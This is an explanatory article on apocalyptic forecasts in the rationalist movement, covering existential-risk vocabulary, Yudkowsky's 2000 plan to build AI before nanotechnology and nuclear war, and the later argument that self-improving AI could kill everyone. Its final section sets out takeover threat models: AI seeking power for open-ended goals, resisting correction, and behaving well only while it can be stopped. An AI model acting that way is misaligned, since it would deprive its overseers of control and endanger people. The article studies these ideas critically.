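# End-of-the-world narratives in the rationalist movement: nuclear war, collapse and uncontrollable AI

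## The rationalist movement and its vocabulary for the end of the world

The rationalist movement is a loose community of bloggers, programmers and researchers that grew up around the website LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The name has nothing to do with the rationalism of Descartes. Members want to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and psychological research on common errors in thinking, and many of them believe that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Since the late 1990s, writers in and around the movement have argued about whether nuclear war, the collapse of civilisation, self-copying molecular machines or uncontrollable AI will come first, and about what people must do beforehand.

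### How the movement formed

The movement's worry about the end of the world came before its interest in rationality. In the late 1990s a mailing list called Extropians brought together transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, such as ageing. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, graded ideas about the future by "shock level" and held that most people could not think coherently about anything too many levels above what they already knew. He started a separate list, SL4, for ideas at the fourth and most shocking level. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

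A member of both lists later recalled in a memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that a main topic on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of human mental work, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky, the member recalled, argued that it would be dangerous. The memoir was written some twenty years after the events and probably merges events from several years, since Yudkowsky set up the institute to hasten AI.

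Yudkowsky found the reasoning on SL4 poor. A community history on LessWrong describes how he tried to teach the list Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then gave up and mostly stopped posting. He next tried in public, on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. There he published a long run of essays on how to think, now known as the Sequences. LessWrong grew out of those essays in February 2009, and its *history of less wrong* notes that some of the first users came over from SL4. Many more came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky serialised from 2010 to 2015. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's readers said they had found the site that way. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular writers, opened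 his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021.

By then the movement also existed offline. It is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses, so they discuss the forecasts with housemates and colleagues as well as with strangers online. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. About 22 per cent of respondents to a 2016 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists. LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism, though this became less common. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with only 8 per cent in 2020.

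Rationalists disagree widely about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued publicly in November and December 2008 about how abruptly a self-improving AI could outgrow the rest of the world. MIRI's leaders now regard human extinction as the default result of further AI development and want an international halt, while other members of the movement work at the companies MIRI wants to stop. According to the memoir of the SL4 days, some people "remain unconvinced to this day" by the original argument. Statements about what "rationalists predict" are therefore usually wrong, because the forecasts are those of particular people.

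### Words for the end

An *eschatology* is a doctrine or story about how the world ends and what, if anything, follows, such as the Christian teaching of the Last Judgement. *Millenarianism* is the belief that a sudden upheaval will soon replace the present order with a better one. The followers of the American preacher William Miller believed this when they awaited Christ's return in 1844. Critics have applied both words to the rationalists, most of whom are atheists (67 per cent of the users who answered a LessWrong survey in 2023).

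The movement's central term is *existential risk*. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car, for example, is a personal and endurable misfortune, while genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. He used "existential" only for global dangers that are terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The impact of a very large asteroid would be one example.

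A world war with conventional weapons does not meet the definition of existential risk, because humanity could recover, and neither does a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Permanent worldwide totalitarianism meets it even if nobody dies, and is an example in the entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work. The word "potential" is important to the definition because Bostrom had in mind humanity's development into something posthuman, so a society that survived but could never get there would count as a catastrophe. Readers who do not want a posthuman future have no reason to accept that part of the definition, though they can accept the part about extinction.

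Bostrom also meant "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people who carried it out did not know that. In this sense of risk, survival alone does not show whether an earlier worry was reasonable.

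In the same paper, Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of likelihood. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in which someone releases bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, followed by the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. A "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth. Most rationalist writers today would put AI first.

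*Civilisational collapse* is the breakdown of large-scale society, but unlike extinction it leaves survivors. People went on farming after the western Roman Empire fell, for example. A nuclear war might cause either collapse or extinction. Bostrom was unsure whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild, because earlier generations have already extracted the most accessible coal, oil and ores, although written knowledge would help if it lasted. A collapse is therefore existential only if it is permanent or if the weakened survivors later die out. Someone who is confident of recovery can rank a nuclear war far below an AI that kills everyone, even if the war would kill billions.

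The remaining terms concern AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used *Singularity* for the creation of intelligence greater than human, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four routes to it: computers that become aware and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same, people joined so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Rationalist writers have mostly had the first in mind, for instance a program that outthinks its designers and then designs its successor. A *seed AI* would be a program that people write for that purpose. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid growth in ability that might follow, as each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself. The phrase comes from the mathematician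 I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not one, because it can do nothing else. *Alignment* means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. In an example of failure from Bostrom's paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

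Finally, *p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. These figures are hard to compare because people may have different time limits in mind, such as 2035 or none at all, and may disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship counts as doom. Bostrom gave a related early estimate in 2002, when he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. His figure covered every cause, not only AI, had no end date and was, by his own description, a subjective opinion.

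### Countdowns, and why they compete

Many of the movement's forecasts take the form of a *countdown*, which combines a threat, an expected date and something people must do before then. The familiar nuclear precedent is the Doomsday Clock. In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, changed from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the project's physicists, drew a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She wanted to convey the scientists' sense that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. She did not calculate the seven minutes; the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her as saying "it suited my eye." Atkins (2023), in *What is the Doomsday Clock?*, reports that the magazine's first editor hoped to frighten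 people into being rational.

The Doomsday Clock comes with a threat and a set of remedies but no date, so nobody can show a setting to be mistaken. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the Bulletin's editors told Americans to be deeply alarmed but declined to say that bombs would fall within a month or a year. In a Q&A reposted by the website Transcend, the Bulletin's staff deny that they are predicting the future. The hands can also go backwards. In 1963, the year of the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the editors moved them from seven minutes to midnight to twelve. By January 2026 the Bulletin had reset the Clock 27 times and had it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

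Vinge's 1993 essay has all three parts. The threat is the end of the human era, possibly through physical extinction. As for the date, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. As for what must come first, he thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them, so he urged people to influence how the change began, for example by working on tools that make humans more intelligent. Forecasts like this can fail, as Good's did. He thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

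The order in which nuclear war and advanced AI arrive matters, because whichever comes first would change or prevent the other. A nuclear war that destroyed the chip factories and the power grid would delay advanced AI for decades, perhaps forever. A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might keep the peace and police other dangerous technologies, while a hostile one might kill everyone. Bostrom therefore included the chance that superintelligence comes before advanced nanotechnology among the things one would have to estimate.

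An invented number shows how much it matters whether nuclear war or superintelligence comes first. Suppose that every year carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, whatever else happens. The chance of a war before superintelligence arrives in year $T$ is then $1 - 0.99^{T}$, which is about 26 per cent if $T$ is 30 and about 10 per cent if $T$ is 10. Someone who expects the AI to be benevolent therefore has a reason to hurry, while someone who expects it to be lethal unless people first solve alignment has a reason to wait, even though each year of delay adds roughly one percentage point of war risk. If the two disasters are equally bad, waiting is worth it when a year's work on alignment lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that. If survivors of the war would rebuild, delay does less harm, which is why the dispute about recovery from collapse keeps coming back.

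The calculation also assumes that the two dangers are independent, and they may not be. In its 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the United States, Russia and China are adding AI to their armed forces, and calls on them to discuss guidelines for its use in nuclear command and control. If competition over AI raises the yearly chance of war, slowing that competition might lower both risks, and the trade-off in the example would shrink or disappear.

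Bostrom suggested that people whose ideas about the future come mainly from films and novels will overrate scenarios that make good drama, such as a race against time. They may also underrate sudden extinction without heroes or warning, because it makes a poor film. He therefore did not infer that the total danger is smaller than it seems.

AI has advanced greatly since Vinge and Bostrom wrote. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

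## The Plan to Singularity (2000): building AI before nanotechnology and nuclear war

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put on the web on the first day of 2000, when he was 20, is the clearest early case of competing countdowns. Yudkowsky (2000) thought AI was the best way to create greater-than-human intelligence, and that molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity before that happened. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He also thought the arrival of nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, might start a nuclear war.

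Yudkowsky defined winning as the existence of at least one being with greater-than-human intelligence and enough power to prevent catastrophe, and losing as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

Yudkowsky planned to win by using ordinary commerce to develop a seed AI, a program that could improve itself. Volunteers would write the core of the AI and give away its source code, as others had done with the operating system Linux. Early versions would help programmers find mistakes in their programs. That would make software cheaper, so companies would adopt the AI, and an industry would grow up around it and contribute improvements to the shared code. In the end a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would rent supercomputers and run the final version. Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough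 to start, but that the project would need $300,000 on hand to be sure of lasting three years. His main evidence that a program could improve itself was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in playing games and designing computer chips.

The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, when the institute already existed. In a note at the top, Yudkowsky called much of the document obsolete because he now expected a small private team to build the seed AI without an industry behind it. The race was part of the plan from the start. His announcement to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000 gives the same target date, 2010, and lists the same chapters on nanotechnology and deadlines.

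### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of an *assembler*, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. Runaway copying, in which the machines consume the biosphere, became known as *grey goo*. In late 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he was hurrying to build AI mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists". If nuclear war did not wipe out humanity in 2000, he wrote, grey goo would do so a few years later. Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, quoted the message in a reply and doubted the prediction. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest.

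A few weeks later, on 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a forecast for the list in *Major Technologies*. He wrote, "Most probable kill: Grey goo; nuclear war provoked by a nanotech threat," and named a seed AI as the best hope. He expected it all to be over by 2025, one way or the other, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

By November 1999 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about grey goo, and thought that any half-sane designer could build assemblers that would not run wild. He had begun reading about the two world wars, and now worried instead about *nanowar*, in which armies use nanotechnology on purpose.

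Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world but did nothing to stop it. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that he could stop only the people who listened to him, and they were probably the best people to have it. His example of a good developer was Zyvex, a small company that was trying to build an assembler. In 1998 his example of a bad one had been Saddam Hussein. He also thought that attacks on nanotechnologists would invite attacks on AI researchers. If nobody could slow nanotechnology, the only option left was to build AI sooner.

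People outside the Extropian movement also feared nanotechnology. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a long *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics might make humans an endangered species. Yudkowsky saw intelligent machines as a way to escape such dangers, whereas Joy counted them among the threats.

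### "Current Rate No Singularity"

To see which technology would come first, Yudkowsky gave each a date in "CRNS time". When a list member asked about one of these dates in September 1999, he explained that CRNS stood for Current Rate No Singularity. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies arrived first to speed it up.

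In the Plan he predicted nanotechnology for about 2010, AI for 2020 and *uploading*, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, for 2040. He started from Drexler's prediction of 2015 for nanotechnology and adjusted it for news since 1995. This gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with the midpoint at 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He described the AI and uploading dates as his best guesses.

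Yudkowsky expected that, without intervention, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology, so someone had to bring it forward by at least that much. He thought this was possible because money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily. Uploading was thirty years behind and needed large laboratories, so he gave up on it as a solution. He preferred 2005 to the target of 2010 for AI because he estimated at least an even chance that nanotechnology would exist by 2010.

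The dates confused people who read them as an ordinary timeline. In August 1999 a list member who wrote as den Otter asked how uploading could take until 2040 if nanotechnology arrived around 2015 and made everything else easy. Yudkowsky replied that it would not take that long. Counting from the arrival of nanotechnology, he expected military "attack goo" after three months, spacecraft after six, shields against accidental goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. He expected no shield against military goo. His whole case for urgency depends on this guessed order, in which the weapons arrive before anyone can defend against them or leave the planet.

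### Why he expected deterrence to fail

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other even after being attacked. Brown had responded to Yudkowsky's forecast with scepticism about accidental grey goo, and Yudkowsky replied the same day by discussing deliberate attack. He argued that nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, could be developed with less visible warning, would be better suited to a first strike, and would bring greater gains to whoever used them. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to such weapons might therefore attack while its own missiles were still effective. "So the world will blow up," he wrote. "This is the logical consequence."

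He relied on a conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that self-copying factories would undo it. A state with such factories could keep doubling its arsenal at little cost. If arsenals doubled every week, for example, a month's head start would give one side sixteen times the weapons of the other, so each would have a strong reason to start building early. Once both were heavily armed, their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, where the side that struck first would have the advantage. New weapons might also disable older ones, including nuclear missiles, and then no government could be sure it could retaliate.

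Gubrud did not share Yudkowsky's timeline. He wrote that there was no race to build assemblers because "no one is even close", and that a serious effort would cost billions and was beyond a small team in the near term. He also expected nuclear weapons to remain a deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. He proposed arms control with verification and, eventually, an integrated international security system. Yudkowsky adopted Gubrud's account of why the balance would be unstable, added a much earlier deadline, and advised his readers not to get sidetracked into politics. The instability argument is reasonable as an account of what would happen if several states had assemblers, but it did not support the claim that a small company might build one by 2010.

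Brown accepted that military use was a more serious problem than an accident, and thought the outcome depended on how quickly the technology matured. On 6 January Brown said that if people learned to automate engineering well before the first assembler, whoever then put nanotechnology to military use would have overwhelming superiority for a few weeks. They would probably hesitate to use it, and would end up in a short arms race and a war that few survived. If automated engineering and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, governments would have time to adjust. Yudkowsky expected the reverse, saying that primitive nanotechnology would lead to wars with "half-baked weapons", while a sudden and complete breakthrough would let the winner take over the world without much fuss.

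By 8 January Brown largely agreed, and proposed that the "danger zone" lay at intermediate speeds of technological progress. He argued that institutions can keep up with slow progress, and that nobody can threaten the leader if progress is extremely fast. At speeds in between, technology changes too quickly for governments but too slowly for the inventor to solve every problem alone, so powerful organisations panic. Neither man had evidence about how fast nanotechnology would actually develop, and Yudkowsky's pessimism came from a guess that it would "start primitive".

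### Nuclear war as a delay

Brown and Yudkowsky also disagreed about nuclear war. Brown called it a myth that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, and said the people spreading it had not studied the numbers. The passage that Yudkowsky quoted gives no numbers either. Brown wrote that it would be feasible to build enough high-yield bombs to end civilisation, but that nobody had come close even at the height of the Cold War. In Brown's view, a nuclear war in 1999 would kill huge numbers of people and return industry to its state before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but a Singularity would still follow.

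Yudkowsky found this reassuring but asked whether humanity "would stand a better chance of survival the second time around". He suspected not. He guessed that the industry needed for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that frightened survivors would be more hostile to harmless ways of raising human intelligence than to destructive nanotechnology. He then asked everyone on the list, whatever they thought of the Singularity, not to start a nuclear war deliberately.

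A year later he included the argument in the Plan, under the heading "After WWIII". He thought a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity, and that Australia might have a good chance of surviving. The war would set the world back "ten or fifty years", and then people would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. The only way he could see to influence that second race was to preserve what people knew about AI and computing hardware. He suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative", a store of research insights and detailed techniques in a place likely to survive, and perhaps a sturdier time capsule in case civilisation took a thousand years to return. The backup makes sense as an answer to his worry of 1999. A war that set AI and nanotechnology back equally would leave nanotechnology ahead, but survivors who inherited the AI research and had to rediscover the rest might get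 AI first.

He took nuclear war seriously. In the same passage he imagined most of the human species dying, which he said was not pleasant to contemplate. But he ranked futures by whether intelligent life could try again, and he thought it could after a nuclear war. He offered no evidence for this beyond the mention of Australia, followed by the words "or not". His precautions were more ambitious for the possibility that nanotechnology came first and left no one to try again. They included self-sufficient "survival stations" in space and a seed AI, designed in advance, that could run by brute force on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

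### The rule for choosing between futures

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between futures *navigation*. A navigator lists the possible futures, assigns each a value, estimates how likely each would be after a given action, and picks the action with the highest expected value. In his example, one action leads to a 30 per cent chance of nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of the Singularity, while the alternative leads to a 20 per cent chance of nanowar and a 45 per cent chance of the Singularity. The navigator must decide whether lowering the chance of nanowar by ten percentage points is worth lowering the chance of the Singularity by five.

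That depends on how bad nanowar is. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar $-L$ and every other future 0. The two actions are then worth

$$V_1 = 0.50 - 0.30L \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_2 = 0.45 - 0.20L.$$

$V_2$ is larger when $0.10L > 0.05$, or $L > 0.5$. The safer action is therefore better for anyone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. If the harm and the benefit are equally large ($L = 1$), the safer action has a value of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the other.

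Setting every other future at 0 ignores the value of futures such as a nuclear war from which people recover and try again. These other futures have a combined probability of 20 per cent after the first action and 35 per cent after the second. If they are worth $r$ on average, the safer action is better when $0.15r + 0.10L > 0.05$. Even someone who regards extinction as no worse than missing the Singularity, so that $L = 0$, should take the safer action if $r$ is more than one third. This could be the case, for instance, if the survivors had a better than one-in-three chance of reaching the Singularity later. Yudkowsky put the idea more briefly in his first rule of navigation: "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently."

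He admitted that he had never done such sums. He thought rough relative sizes were usually enough, and that navigation was the wrong tool for a decision if small changes in the estimates changed the advice. He took from the formula a habit of asking how far an action would shift the probabilities, instead of how probable a future was to begin with. For example, Yudkowsky thought that people who preferred the first superhuman mind to be an uploaded human should still not sabotage AI projects, because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

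Yudkowsky (2000) wrote a companion document, *The Singularitarian Principles*, to define the community he wanted. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it, not someone who merely expects it. The principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate the Singularity brought to the rest of humanity, and to count another group's success as their own. That would give AI builders, who were already trying to finish before nanotechnology arrived, one less reason to race each other. The principle of Ultratechnology described the Singularity as a natural event that people would cause with machines. People could believe it was the same as a religious apocalypse, but they should keep the terms separate, and anyone who wanted Armageddon for its own sake should call themselves an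 "Armageddonist".

### The objection that AI was just as dangerous

The rule favours hurrying AI only if it is safer to develop AI before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky projected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. Almost any alternative looked better to him, so he concluded that it was too dangerous to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

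Several members of the list objected at the time. Eugene Leitl, whom Brown quoted in September 1999, thought that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology, and that it was foolish to count on the first superhuman mind to hold back so that everyone else could catch up. Den Otter put the chance that a fully rational AI would kill everyone at "99.something" per cent, and hoped that people could use nanotechnology to upgrade themselves and escape into space. With that estimate, Yudkowsky's own rule recommends the opposite policy. Yudkowsky replied by asking who is more likely to be totally wrong about a controversial question without direct evidence, someone who is 70 per cent sure or someone who is 99 per cent sure. This was a fair objection to den Otter, but it also applied to Yudkowsky, who had called the destruction of the world a logical consequence.

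In the August message, Yudkowsky also wondered whether he was as naive about the abuse of AI as he accused Zyvex of being about weapons, and whether any technology that could save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a self-improving AI would jump so abruptly from below human intelligence to far above it that nobody would have time to misuse it. He wrote that AI differed from nanotechnology as a weapon because "an AI can have a conscience". He did not yet have a method for ensuring that it would, and for this reason he began to describe AI as a threat in his writing from 2001, after earlier presenting it as a way to save the world.

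### How the dates turned out

Yudkowsky gave his most exact dates in *The next 100 months*, a message he sent on 18 October 1999 and described as his "hoped-for timeline". Little happens in the first eight years, though the Singularity Institute starts a custom of donating computers' spare capacity to a charity on the eighth of each month, and reserves January 2008 for itself. At 9 a.m. on 8 January, a seed AI starts to rewrite itself. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and orders an assembler, which by 11 a.m. is copying itself unseen through the atmosphere. The Singularity follows at 2 p.m., with "No time to panic." Nanotechnology also arrives in this story, but under the AI's control. By the time of the Plan, Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, because it would tempt governments to regulate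 and the public to protest.

Yudkowsky gave 8 January 2008 as a hope rather than a forecast, so its uneventful passing does not count as a failed prediction. The other dates are easier to assess.

| What Yudkowsky dated | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Midpoint about 2010; 95 per cent between 2002 and 2020 | No general-purpose assembler exists |
| AI, without special effort | 2020 | Very capable AI exists, but no Singularity has occurred |
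| Seed AI, as a target | 2005 to 2010 | Missed |
| Singularity or extinction | 2025, at the latest 2040 | Neither; the outer limit is still open |
| Uploading, without nanotechnology | 2040 | Still open |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was the date for nanotechnology, on which the plan depended. He estimated a less than 5 per cent chance that the world would reach 2021 without assemblers. AI has come much closer to its predicted date, so he also had the order wrong, and the deadline that justified the hurry never existed. He was more accurate about AI's uses, expecting it to be especially suited to programming, as it has proved to be.

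The forecast of nuclear war is harder to judge. Yudkowsky expected one because of nanotechnology, which never came, so the absence of nuclear war since 2000 is very little evidence about whether deterrence would hold between states with assemblers.

Yudkowsky at first moved his predicted dates earlier. In January 2001 he explained that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, that he had cut his estimate of the computing power AI needed by a factor of a thousand or more, and that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where the project plans and funding were, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 January.

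On his personal website, Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. A dispute over whether his old forecasts should still count against him began in 2022, when Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with extinction as the default result, and that this belief was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI. That date is slightly unfair to the Plan, which gives 2010 as the midpoint of a range.

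Defenders replied that bringing up the forecast was like criticising someone for a bad high-school essay. In later reflections Garfinkel rejected the comparison, because few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI. One commenter thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky was more valuable for noticing which ideas to take seriously than for his exact probabilities.

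Garfinkel is right that the episode is evidence of overconfidence, and a disavowal does not change that. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because in 1999 nobody had even a poor assembler whose progress could be measured, and Yudkowsky was extrapolating from press reports and investment. People who forecast AI today can test working systems and watch them improve.

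## 2001 to 2008: self-improving AI changes from rescue to threat

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted self-improving AI built as soon as possible because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world first, and he only hoped that the AI would turn out to have a conscience. By 2008 he thought that an AI whose makers relied on such a hope would probably kill everyone. The argument he developed in those years still underlies most of the movement's writing about AI. Unlike with the nanotechnology forecast, researchers can now test some of its steps on working systems.

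### Friendly AI

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document nearly as long as a book. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, from the point where they can make real-world plans to any level they reach afterwards. He thought such systems might far surpass human intelligence very quickly, because they could rewrite themselves, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed, which he said would "fail utterly in the long term". He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

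That is already a theory of danger, but Yudkowsky was optimistic about the solution. He considered a sceptic's story about an AI given the task of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The story is much like the giant calculator that Bostrom described a year later. Yudkowsky replied that it works only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, the design might need no compromises.

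An AI could understand a judgement without acting on it, however, just as a con man may understand what his victim would object to. Most of the document describes goal systems meant to make an AI act on the judgements it understands. Yudkowsky expected them to work partly because he thought selfishness was a product of evolution that an AI would have no reason to share. He also still favoured developing AI quickly. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The front of the document includes brief praise from Drexler, whose assemblers had been the reason for the old deadline.

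In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts on Overcoming Bias about his own past mistakes. In the late 1990s, he recalled, he had believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. When he first saw problems with this belief, he kept it and took up Friendly AI as a precaution, in case the machine failed to find the right goals unaided. He continued with the same plan as his reasons for it changed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he concluded that the plan could have killed everybody if he had been able to carry it out, and that his good intentions would have made no difference.

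Yudkowsky wrote these posts to teach a lesson about reasoning, so they probably make the story neater than it was. But their main admission fits his messages from 1999.

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) presented the new view to academic readers, in a volume that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky (2006) had finished a draft two years earlier. He opens the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, as he had done in 1999.

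### The argument step by step

The argument begins with I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. This follows from the definition, but whether anyone can build such a machine is an empirical question. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

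*Self-redesign* is an empirical step. An AI has to be able to change its own program or build a successor, and it has to be able to find improvements to make. People have never had this option, since a neuroscientist who learns how memory works cannot rewire their own. A program is easier to edit, but an AI that is good at editing programs may still be unable to find changes that would make it more intelligent.

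*Rapid growth* is also empirical. Yudkowsky's chapter compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Research had moved only as fast as the physicists worked, but once the reactor was big enough, the chain reaction moved at its own speed. It could grow only if each neutron led, on average, to more than one other. Yudkowsky wrote that there is likewise a great difference between one improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements and one that triggers 1.0006. At 0.9994, a single improvement leads to about 1,670 in all before the process dies out, whereas at 1.0006 the expected number has no limit. The comparison explains why a small difference could matter enormously, but it is not evidence that an improvement in AI would trigger more than one further improvement, or fewer.

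The next step in the argument is that *goals are independent of intelligence*, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. Being good at achieving goals does not settle which goals to pursue. A chess program that searches for the best move will search equally well for the worst one if a programmer reverses a sign. The claim is conceptual, and philosophers dispute it. Some hold that a fully rational being would recognise moral reasons and be moved by them, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1997. Even if the thesis is true, it only means that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. Companies do not pick goals at random, so how likely such a machine is depends on how people train it, which is again an empirical question.

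Power is useful for almost any goal. An AI with the goal of proving theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if it is switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked through this reasoning in a 2008 paper on the "basic drives" of AI. By this reasoning, an AI could be lethal without malice. In the best-known phrase of Yudkowsky's chapter, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument is a conceptual one about planning, and it is strongest for goals with no natural end. An AI that has to sort one list by noon gains little by seizing a power station. Experiments are needed to find out whether the systems that companies actually build pursue open-ended goals, and whether they accept limits on how they pursue them.

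The conclusion also assumes that there will be no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they cannot do this if the first serious failure is an AI that can stop them correcting it. In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a mind like a human one running a million times faster, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. The assumption is empirical and depends heavily on AI's abilities growing rapidly. If AI takes decades to pass human ability, people will see many failures in weaker systems first. They might still learn the wrong lessons, since an AI that behaves well while it can be stopped may not do so afterwards.

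### How much depends on one exponent

A simple equation shows what people disagree about when they disagree about speed. Let $I$ be an AI's ability and suppose that it improves itself at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{p}.$$

Here $k$ sets the overall pace and $p$ sets how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If $p$ is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If $p$ is 2 it improves four times as fast, and if $p$ is 0.5 only about 1.4 times, perhaps because the remaining improvements are harder to find. With $k$ and the starting ability both set to 1, the solutions are

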